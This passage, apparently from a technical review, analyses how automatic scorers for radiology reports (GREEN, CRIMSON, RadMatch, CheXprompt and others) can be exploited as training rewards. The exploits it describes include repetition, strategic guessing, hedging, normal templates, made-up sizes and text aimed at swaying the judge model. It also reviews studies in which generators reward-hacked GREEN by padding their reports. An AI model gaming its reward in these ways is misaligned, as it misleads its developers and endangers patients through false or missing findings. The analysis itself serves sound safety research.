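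Repetition can also raise RaTEScore. In the Foley catheter example from Zhao and colleagues, the final score was 0.655. If the candidate mentions the catheter a second time, the perfectly matched term counts twice in the average over the candidate's terms, which was 0.644:

C = (2 × 0.91 + 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.36) / (2 × 0.91 + 0.94) = 0.761

The average over the reference's terms stays at 0.666 because the reference is the same. The final score rises to 0.71, though the candidate still means the opposite of the reference. More mentions would bring the score closer to 0.80 but never above it, because the score is a harmonic mean and one of its two averages is fixed.

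This works only if the program keeps duplicate terms. RaTEScore's functions for splitting the text, collecting the tagged terms and comparing them contain no step that removes duplicates.

CRIMSON has a similar gap. The earlier candidate, which reports an effusion correctly, omits a pneumothorax and invents a nodule, scores 0. If the judge model lists the effusion as two matches, the credit doubles and the score rises to (1.0 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33. The maximum score of 1 given by Baharoon and colleagues holds only if the judge model merges repeats.

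Repeating a correct sentence doesn't improve a plain error count. It may worsen FineRadScore's sum, because the judge model might delete the repeated line, which would add at least 1 to the sum.

### When a guess raises GREEN

Now suppose the generator's evidence for pneumonia is inconclusive. Let p be the chance that the reference reports it. The rest of the candidate has M matches and E significant errors, so with n = M + E, the GREEN score without the pneumonia is G = M / n. If neither report mentions pneumonia, the score stays at G.

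Stating the pneumonia adds a match with probability p and an error otherwise. Leaving it out adds an error with probability p. The expected scores are:

stated: (M + p) / (n + 1)

left out: p × M / (n + 1) + (1 − p) × M / n

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

difference = (p − (1 − p) × G) / (n + 1)

Stating the pneumonia therefore raises the expected score when

p > G / (1 + G)

| GREEN score of the rest of the report | Chance above which a guess pays |
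|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 |

The worse the report is, the more a generator gains under GREEN by guessing, because another error barely lowers a score that is already low. Suppose the rest of a report has one match and three errors, and the chance of pneumonia is 30%. Leaving the pneumonia out gives an expected GREEN score of 0.235, and stating it gives 0.26. But stating it adds 0.7 errors on average, while leaving it out adds 0.3. A generator would therefore learn to state the pneumonia if trained on GREEN, but to leave it out if trained on an error count.

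GREEN has no threshold for mentioning trivial findings. If the judge model labels a false mention of a worn spine insignificant, the error does not lower the score, while a correct mention adds a match. A generator could therefore raise its expected score by mentioning a worn spine in every report.

Normal statements can also raise the score. Suppose the reference says "pneumonia" with probability p and "no pneumonia" otherwise, and the judge model counts normal statements as matches. A denial then earns a match with probability 1 − p, so asserting pneumonia beats denying it only when p is above one half, and saying nothing never beats a denial. In that case, GREEN would reward a generator for covering every item on the radiologist's usual list.

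### Error counts and FineRadScore

With a plain error count, stating the pneumonia adds 1 − p expected errors and leaving it out adds p. Stating it therefore gives the better expected score when p is above one half, whatever the rest of the report contains. This applies to CheXprompt, GREEN's error count and RadMatch's count of significant errors.

A threshold of one half is stricter than GREEN's, but it isn't necessarily right for patients. A generator that assigns a 40% probability to a tension pneumothorax would get a better expected score by leaving it out, though most doctors would want to know about it. Developers could lower the threshold by weighting omissions more heavily. If an omission counted four times as much as a false finding, the threshold would be 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20.

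FineRadScore's sum also has a threshold of one half when the judge model gives both mistakes the same severity. If the judge rated a missed pneumonia 3 and a false one 2, the threshold would fall to 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40.

With the maximum, once a report contains an urgent error, which counts as 3, no further error rated 3 or lower changes the result. The generator could then invent or omit a nodule without changing its reward. A weak generator that makes an urgent error in nearly every report would learn little from this reward about its other mistakes.

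### CRIMSON's thresholds

For CRIMSON, let w be the weight of the uncertain finding and W the weight of the reference's other findings. As long as the score can't fall below zero, a correct guess gains w / (W + w) and a wrong one loses w / W. The loss is larger because the reference has less total weight when the finding is absent. Stating the finding pays when

p > (W + w) / (2W + w)

This is only slightly above one half if the other findings outweigh the uncertain one. It needs separate calculations when the reference has no other weighted findings and when the score is already negative. In the negative case, let A be the amount by which the false findings outweigh the credit. If A is at least w, the threshold is

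p > (1 − w / (1 + A)) / 2

| Rest of the report | Nodule (weight 0.5) | Tension pneumothorax (weight 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Other reference findings weigh 2, score stays positive | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| No other weighted findings in either report | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Negative score, A = 1 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, a generator must assign a higher probability to a tension pneumothorax than to a nodule before mentioning the finding improves its expected score. For patient safety, the threshold should be lower for the pneumothorax. CRIMSON weights urgent findings more heavily, but this increases the penalty for a false alarm as well as for an omission.

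The result in the last row has a different cause. CRIMSON compresses negative scores, so once a report's score is below zero, each additional false finding lowers the score by less than the one before. This gives a generator an incentive to add uncertain findings to a report that is already bad.

### Hedging

If the judge model scores a hedge such as "possible pneumonia" the same as a plain assertion, the hedge raises the expected GREEN score whenever the assertion would. If it instead counts a correct hedge as a match but an unsupported one as an insignificant error, hedging raises the expected score whenever the finding has any chance of being present.

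CRIMSON can discourage hedging too strongly. Suppose the reference either asserts pneumonia or doesn't mention it, pneumonia weighs 0.5, and the judge model rates the hedge as a significant certainty error. A correct hedge then gets half the credit, while an unsupported one is penalized the full 0.5. With W = 2 and a positive score, "possible pneumonia" scores better than omitting pneumonia only when p is above 0.71. A plain assertion scores better than omission when p is above 0.56, and it always scores at least as well as the hedge.

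Under RadMatch, the best choice depends on how the radiologist is likely to phrase the finding. Suppose the reference has a 30% chance of "pneumonia", a 40% chance of "possible pneumonia" and a 30% chance of neither. Hedging adds an expected 0.6 errors, while asserting the pneumonia or leaving it out adds 0.7. If the chance of "possible pneumonia" falls to 20% and the chance of neither rises to 50%, hedging adds 0.8 errors and leaving it out adds 0.5. RadMatch would therefore reward a generator for predicting the radiologist's wording rather than for judging the patient's risk.

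### Always writing a normal report

If a generator is never more than 50% sure of any abnormality, it gets its best expected score on a plain error count by writing a normal report for every patient. The normal template's good results on CT fit this. On Merlin-CT, for example, only 39% of the significant findings that nnFoundationViT reported matched the reference without a major error.

Corbière and colleagues also scored an empty report. On Merlin-CT, it had 5.40 significant errors and the normal template had 5.34, so the template's normal statements barely lowered the count. They lowered it more on MIMIC-CXR, where the empty report had 2.86 errors and the template had 2.53.

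GREEN can score the template much higher than CRIMSON does. If the reference contains eight normal statements and two abnormalities, and the template matches all eight normal statements, GREEN gives it 8 / 10 = 0.80, while CRIMSON gives it 0.

But CRIMSON gives a normal report 1 when the reference is normal too, so a test set with many normal X-rays rewards the template well. Suppose 60% of the references are normal. A generator that always writes a normal report averages 0.60. Another generator describes every abnormal chest perfectly but invents a nodule in half of the normal ones, each of which then scores −0.33. Its average is

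0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × (−0.33) = 0.60

The two generators get the same reward, though one finds every abnormality and the other never uses the image. If each abnormal chest has one significant finding, the generator that uses the image does slightly better on an error count, with 0.30 errors per report against 0.40.

### Made-up sizes

RadMatch's rules can reward a generator for making up the size of a mass. When the reference gives the size of a mass, RadMatch counts a missing size as a major error, the same as a wrong one. When the reference gives no size, stating one isn't an error. A generator that can't measure a mass therefore loses nothing by guessing, and it scores higher whenever the guess is within 20% of the reference and on the same side of every size limit that affects treatment.

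This could matter for real generators. On Merlin-CT, NV-Reason-CT gave a size for only 13 of the 1,852 matched findings whose size the reference stated. nnFoundationViT gave most of the sizes and got 58% right. Some of that accuracy may come from measuring the image, but guessing the typical size for each kind of finding would also be right some of the time.

Understating a size can remove the penalty for a false finding. On CT, RadMatch classes a lung nodule under 6 mm as routine, but a "small" nodule with no stated size as notable. When a nodule is uncertain, a generator could therefore write "5 mm nodule". If the reference mentions no nodule, the false finding isn't counted as a significant error unless the doctor had asked about nodules. If the reference mentions a small nodule in the same place without a size, the two findings match.

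### RadMatch's padding test

Training with GREEN as the reward had produced much longer reports, so Corbière and colleagues tested whether padding improves a score. They added text to each of the 200 ReXVal candidate reports and rescored them with GREEN and with RadMatch's count of all errors.

| Text added to each candidate | Change in RadMatch's error count | Change in GREEN score |
|---|---|---|
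| The whole candidate again | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Five generic normal statements | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | +2.33 | −0.32 |

Repetition raised the GREEN score, as expected from its formula if the judge model counts at least some matches twice. RadMatch's count stayed the same for 94.5% of the reports.

Repeating the candidates hardly changed GREEN's agreement with the radiologists, moving tau from 0.62 to 0.63. Every candidate had the same padding, so most kept their places in the ranking. A high tau therefore doesn't show that a score is safe to use as a reward.

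Adding normal statements lowered the GREEN score on ReXVal, whose texts are impressions. Impressions list few normal findings, so the added statements often had nothing to match. The same padding might still raise the score on findings sections with long lists of normal statements.

The unsupported hedged statements worsened the scores from both scorers. However, the test used the same three statements for every patient. A generator that hedged only where the image looked suspicious would be right more often, and the test doesn't show whether such hedges would improve its scores.

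A pure error count resists padding because it gives no points for matches. An extra sentence can improve the count only by adding something the candidate left out or correcting something it got wrong. RadMatch also merges sentences that describe the same observation, and any copies it fails to merge can still match the same reference finding. GREEN's error count should resist repetition for the same reason, although Corbière and colleagues tested only its score.

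RadMatch's precision, the share of the candidate's significant findings that are correct, lacks this protection. If RadMatch failed to merge a repeated correct finding, both copies would count as correct and precision would rise. The error count is therefore a better choice for a reward that resists padding.

Error counts tend to favour short reports, but this matters less in training than when comparing reports on different patients. In training, each report is scored against a fixed reference, so cutting a significant finding improves the expected score only if the finding was more likely wrong than right.

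### What an error count still rewards

An error count can still reward mistakes that the judge model misses. RadMatch missed 13 of the 88 significant errors in the radiologists' audit. If it missed each error independently at that rate, a report with two significant errors would be scored as having none about 2% of the time. That would hardly affect an average over a test set, but training that tries many versions of a report and reinforces the best-scoring ones would favour the reports whose errors were missed. The generator could then learn wording that makes the judge model miss errors.

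In all the calculations above, p is the chance that the reference reports a finding, not the chance that the patient has it. Suppose a generator assigns an 80% probability to a faint nodule being present, but radiologists mention only half of such nodules. Then p is 0.40, and an error count rewards the generator for leaving out a nodule that is probably there.

Finally, a generator might write text that influences the judge model directly, such as a statement that the report fully agrees with the reference. The padding test includes no such text. RadMatch may offer some protection because its matching model receives only the extracted list of findings, not the full report. But its extraction stage still processes everything the generator wrote, and a judge model that receives both full reports in a single call lacks this protection.

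## What happened when generators were trained on these scores

GREEN's formula implies that a generator trained to raise the score will repeat itself, and at least one has. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), a team that included GREEN's first author, used GREEN to train two chest X-ray generators. In one setting, training made a generator's reports two and a half times as long.

### Preference pairs without radiologists

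Report generators are usually trained to predict the next word of a radiologist's report. Chatbot developers add another stage, in which people pick the better of two answers and the model is trained to write more like the preferred one. Radiologists' time is too expensive for this, so Hein and colleagues used a scorer to pick the better reports.

The researchers started with CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter generator, and 80,000 examples from MIMIC-CXR. CheXagent wrote four reports for each example, and GREEN scored them against the radiologist's report. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reports formed a preference pair. The researchers dropped the 1.6% of examples where all four reports tied. The preferred reports averaged 0.63 on GREEN and the rejected ones 0.26.

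The researchers also made pairs with BERTScore as the judge. They then repeated the procedure with CheXagent-2, a smaller and newer generator that also receives the reason for the examination.

### Direct preference optimisation

The usual way to train on preferences has two stages. Developers train a reward model on the pairs, then let the generator write new reports and adjust it to raise the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair, it makes the generator more likely to write the preferred report and less likely to write the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy from before training:

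margin = log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Training lowers the loss, where P is the generator's probability of writing a report, P₀ is the frozen copy's, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The formula comes from the goal of the two-stage method, which is a high reward minus β times the drift from the frozen copy. The generator that best meets this goal satisfies

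reward = β × log(P / P₀) + constant

where the constant is the same for every report on one image. It cancels when two reports are compared, so a pair can train the generator without anyone calculating a reward.

Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred report and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to 1.39. With β at 0.05, the loss only falls to 0.659, so the generator can keep lowering it by moving further from the frozen copy, while a larger β keeps the generator closer to that copy.

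GREEN's score determines only which report is preferred and isn't part of the DPO loss, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one. DPO also reinforces whatever else the preferred reports have in common, including length. CheXagent's preferred reports averaged 56.3 words and its rejected ones 52.7.

Hein and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods:

- LC-DPO corrects for length, so a pair teaches the generator less when the preferred report is longer.
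- IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.
- KTO needs no pairs, only a label marking each report as good or bad.
- ORPO adds a penalty on rejected reports to ordinary imitation and needs no frozen copy.

### How GREEN lengthened the reports

For each method, the researchers trained several versions of CheXagent on GREEN's preferences, using different settings, such as three values of β for DPO. They chose the best version using reports kept out of training. The table shows the length of the reports from the versions chosen by GREEN and from those chosen by a length-controlled score.

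| Method | Words per report, version chosen by GREEN | Words per report, version chosen by length-controlled GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |

The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. Hein and colleagues read the long reports and found that most of the extra text was repetition, word for word or in meaning. They say this is very likely reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. With BERTScore as the judge, they saw no such link between length and score.

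In the training pairs, the reports preferred by GREEN score were only 7% longer than the rejected ones, but DPO training on these pairs made the generated reports 151% longer in the version selected by GREEN score. Even LC-DPO doubled the length when its setting was selected by GREEN score, because the selected version had a weak length correction.

The length-controlled score, LC-GREEN, divides GREEN by the candidate's relative length whenever the candidate is longer than the reference:

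LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(L, 1)

L = words in the candidate / words in the reference

The earlier candidate, with four matches, two false findings and two omissions, has a GREEN score of 0.50, and writing the whole report twice raises it to 0.57. If the candidate was already as long as the reference, doubling it makes L 2 and LC-GREEN falls to 0.29. If it was half as long, doubling it makes L 1 and LC-GREEN is 0.57, so LC-GREEN doesn't penalise padding up to the reference's length. It also penalises longer reports that contain no repetition. A report that matches every finding in 20% more words than the radiologist used scores 0.83.

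Hein and colleagues used LC-GREEN only to choose among versions they had already trained, because relabelling the pairs and training again would have taken more computing power than they had. The drop from 140.2 to 68.7 words therefore shows that LC-GREEN can be used to pick out a less wordy version, but not what a generator would learn if it were trained on LC-GREEN scores.

Some inflation also remained. On reports from CheXpert Plus, which the researchers didn't use for this training, the chosen DPO version scored 30% higher than the original CheXagent on GREEN but only 10% higher on LC-GREEN.

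### Did the reports become more accurate?

A higher GREEN score is weak evidence of improvement in a model trained on preferences derived from GREEN, so Hein and colleagues used CheXbert as a separate check. Before this training, CheXagent averaged 47.9 out of 100 across four versions of the CheXbert F1 score.

| Method | CheXbert average, trained with GREEN as judge | CheXbert average, trained with BERTScore as judge |
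|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| LC-DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |

Training with GREEN as the judge improved the reports by up to 7.9% on this measure. Training with BERTScore, a general-purpose text metric with no medical knowledge, improved them by up to 14.0% and did better with every method. When the reports were scored with GREEN itself, training with GREEN did better, raising the score by 29% to 32%, compared with 14% to 22% for BERTScore.

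The researchers suggest that reward hacking may explain the difference. The quality of the pairs doesn't seem to explain it, because the reports each judge preferred had almost the same average CheXbert score (about 0.65 on a scale of 0 to 1).

CheXbert is a useful check because mentioning the same effusion twice doesn't change its label. But it can't detect a wrong side or severity, and its average can hide losses on single conditions. In the KTO version trained with GREEN, F1 for pneumothorax rose from 0.44 to 0.55, while F1 for fractures fell from 0.24 to 0.12. All five methods made CheXagent worse at fractures with GREEN as the judge. Fractures are uncommon, so their scores are unstable.

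### CheXagent-2 behaved differently

CheXagent-2 received only DPO training. Its reports grew only from 46.8 to 60.9 words when the setting was selected by GREEN score, and to 54.7 when it was selected by LC-GREEN, even though the preferred reports in its GREEN pairs were 19% longer than the rejected ones. That gap was much wider than in CheXagent's pairs.

Hein and colleagues point out that CheXagent-2 had been writing shorter reports than the radiologists, so the extra words brought its reports closer to theirs in length. Some of the added text could be findings it used to leave out. Another possible reason is that, in testing, CheXagent-2 always chose the most likely next word, while CheXagent sampled at random.

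This generator also did better when trained with GREEN than with BERTScore. The CheXbert average rose from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN and was 55.0 with BERTScore. These differences are small, and only one of the four F1 scores behind the average improved significantly. For pneumonia, however, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with GREEN and fell to 0.07 with BERTScore, even though training with BERTScore left the average almost unchanged.

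A radiologist also marked 18 reports on three X-rays, comparing both generators before and after training. The versions trained with GREEN had no outright errors, but the versions trained with BERTScore had some. For CheXagent, this finding is the opposite of the CheXbert result.

The marked reports still contained repetition, even though the researchers had controlled for length. On one X-ray, CheXagent-2 trained with GREEN wrote "There is no pneumothorax" and later "There is no evidence of pneumothorax". It also repeated that there was no pleural effusion. A version trained with BERTScore repeated itself on another X-ray.

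Three X-rays are too few to decide which judge is better. The researchers also trained each version only once, so another run might have produced a different ranking. The training was offline, which means the original generator wrote all the pairs before training began. GREEN never scored the reports the generator wrote as it changed, so the generator couldn't try new wording and learn which kinds raised its GREEN score.

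### Reinforcement learning with newer generators

Most later work uses online reinforcement learning, which does allow that kind of trial and error. In the common method, GRPO, the generator writes a group of reports for one image and a program gives each a reward. Training makes the reports that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The generator writes new reports at each step, so the program has to score them throughout training.

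Slow scorers can make training take much longer. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained their generator, RadVLM, for 300 steps with 512 prompts per step and eight reports per prompt, which comes to about 1.2 million reports. At one second per report, a single copy of GREEN would need two weeks to score them.

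Gundersen and colleagues used RadCliQ as the reward instead of GREEN, and ran 32 copies of it. They left the use of GREEN for future work, partly because a language-model judge needs extra protection against reward hacking. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) left GREEN out of its reward because of GREEN's delay and cost, but included RaTEScore.

Several 2026 projects use no language-model scorer in the reward:

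- Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, use BLEU-4, because it varies little and tends to rise along with clinical metrics.
- Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, use CheXbert's F1 and later add a little BLEU.
- Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, compare sentence embeddings.

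Others have used the scorers directly. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) combined GREEN with BERTScore and RadGraph. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added CheXprompt to a mixture of older metrics. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) describes DPO training for CT reports with GREEN as the judge. This is risky because GREEN agreed poorly with radiologists on the CT reports in MetricEval-BodyCT. None of these projects used CRIMSON, RadMatch or RadFact as a reward.

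### Did the gains carry over to other scorers?

If a generator has only learned to exploit its reward, its score on a metric not used in the reward shouldn't improve much. Three of these projects report such a score before and after reinforcement learning on MIMIC-CXR.

| Generator | Scorers in the reward | Scorer outside the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | RadCliQ | GREEN | 0.291 | 0.327 |
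| EditGRPO | RadGraph, CheXbert, RaTEScore | GREEN | 0.358 | 0.383 |
| CARE-X | BERTScore, RadGraph, GREEN | RaTEScore | 0.584 | 0.607 |

The RadVLM result is the most convincing because GREEN rose while the average report shrank from 207 to 171 characters, so padding can't explain the gain. Training with RadGraph as the only reward cut the reports to 93 characters and lowered GREEN.

Much of EditGRPO's gain probably came from the training method rather than the reward. A program edits half of the reports in each group. It uses RaTEScore's tagger to find wrong or missing findings and copies in sentences from the reference. When Zhang and colleagues used the same reward without these edits, RaTEScore rose only from 0.543 to 0.546 and GREEN from 0.358 to 0.363.

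They also applied GRPO to a general-purpose model that hadn't first learned from radiologists' reports, and it often fell back on reporting no abnormality. Its CheXbert F1, averaged over 14 labels, was 0.10, yet its GREEN score was 0.27, higher than the 0.24 for CheXagent and 0.23 for MedGemma in the same comparison. Because GREEN can give credit for statements of normal findings, it may be slow to reveal this kind of collapse.

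CARE-X included GREEN in its reward, and RaTEScore rose on all four test collections. But RaTEScore is a weak check on GREEN, because repetition can raise both scores. A similarity score based on CheXbert's labels rose on three collections but fell on CheXpert Plus, from 0.448 to 0.418.

Ranjit and colleagues rely more on CRIMSON, which they kept out of the reward. On every collection, CARE-X had a higher CRIMSON score than the three generators they compared it with, and they take this as strong evidence of better quality. But they never measured CRIMSON before reinforcement learning, so these scores can't show whether that stage helped. CARE-X also differs from the other generators in its design and training data.

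GREEN and CRIMSON also disagree about which generator is better.

| Collection and generator | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray, MedGemma | 0.724 | 0.524 |
| IU-Xray, CARE-X | 0.630 | 0.666 |
| ReXGradient, MedGemma | 0.566 | 0.282 |
| ReXGradient, CARE-X | 0.506 | 0.448 |

CARE-X was trained on GREEN but still scored lower than MedGemma on it in both collections. This may again be because GREEN gives credit for normal statements, which CRIMSON ignores. A normal template report might score higher than CARE-X's 0.666 on IU-Xray, because most of that collection is normal and Baharoon and colleagues give such a template the full score of 1 on a normal X-ray.

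### CheXprompt as a reward

Liu and colleagues trained their generator, UniRG-CXR, in two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, the reward combined BERTScore, RadGraph and a similarity score based on CheXbert's labels. In the second, they added CheXprompt with a weight of 0.5, converting its error count into a reward:

reward = 1 / (errors + 1)

Under this formula, correcting the only error in a report raises the reward from 0.50 to 1, while going from five errors to four raises it only from 0.17 to 0.20. Training therefore favors perfecting reports that are already good over correcting an error in a report with many, even if that error is dangerous.

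The number of errors per report fell steadily during training when the reward included CheXprompt, but fluctuated with no lasting improvement when it didn't. CheXprompt also counted the errors, so the drop could mean either that the generator made fewer errors or that it shifted to errors that CheXprompt misses.

Four radiologists provided a better check. They saw the X-rays and rated reports from four generators on a scale of 1 to 5.

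| Generator | Overall rating | Significant false findings per report | Significant omissions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

This is the strongest human evidence from any of these projects, and it suggests that a generator can be trained on CheXprompt scores without its reports becoming obviously worse. It doesn't show that this training made the reports better, because the radiologists didn't rate a version from before the second stage.

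### Safeguards

Most of these projects subtract a penalty from the reward to limit how far the generator can move from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two versions' word probabilities differ. Liu and colleagues added it only when the reward included CheXprompt, to stop the generator from over-optimising CheXprompt's score. The penalty applies to harmful and useful changes alike, so one strong enough to prevent all reward hacking may also prevent much of the learning.

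Guo and colleagues relax the penalty for reports that score above their group's average and tighten it for those that score below, especially when the earlier version's predictions were uncertain. This should help when the reward is reliable, but reports that exploit an unreliable reward also score above average, so the method relaxes the penalty for the reports that need it most.

Guo and colleagues also reset the generator at regular intervals to whichever version has scored best on a separate set of X-rays. Other methods penalize the generator for moving away from an average of its recent versions. If the generator starts exploiting the reward, that average gradually shifts to include the exploit, and the penalty stops correcting it. The reset avoids this problem, but it depends on the score used to pick the best version. That score is a mixture of text metrics and RadGraph, which could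 also miss a dangerous error.

Mixing several scorers in the reward makes it harder to exploit any one of them. Liu and colleagues found that their staged mixture did better overall than single rewards or simpler combinations. The mixture protects against a fault only if at least one scorer penalises it, so combining scorers that each treat all significant errors alike doesn't correct that flaw.

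Developers could also change the score itself. The padding test by Corbière and colleagues suggests that RadMatch's error count would resist repetition better than GREEN's score does, but they tested fixed text, not a generator that could learn in training what RadMatch misses. LC-GREEN hasn't been tested with such a generator either, since Hein and colleagues used it only for selection.

### The experiment still needed

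None of these projects shows how long a generator can be trained on a scorer before the score stops reflecting quality. Researchers could test this by training one generator on a single scorer, with a low KL penalty, and saving a version at regular intervals. Radiologists would then grade reports from each version on the same X-rays, without knowing which version produced them. If the score kept rising after the radiologists' grades had levelled off or fallen, the version where this began would show how far that scorer could be trusted as a reward.

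The radiologists would need the images as well as the reference reports, so that their grades didn't inherit the references' mistakes.

Radiologists might recognize reports from later versions of the generator by their repetition. To prevent this, researchers could remove repeated sentences before the radiologists count clinical errors, then have other radiologists rate the unedited reports for usefulness. This would also show whether the generator had become less accurate or only more tedious to read.

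The cost would be manageable. Suppose the difference in significant errors between two versions' reports on the same X-ray has a standard deviation of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 errors per report, the researchers would need about

7.84 × 1.5² / 0.3² = 196 X-rays

Six versions would then produce about 1,200 reports. If one radiologist read each report, that would match the 1,200 readings in ReXVal, though looking at the images would make each reading slower. Comparing GREEN's score with its error count would double the work, and so would repeating each training run to check that the result wasn't luck.
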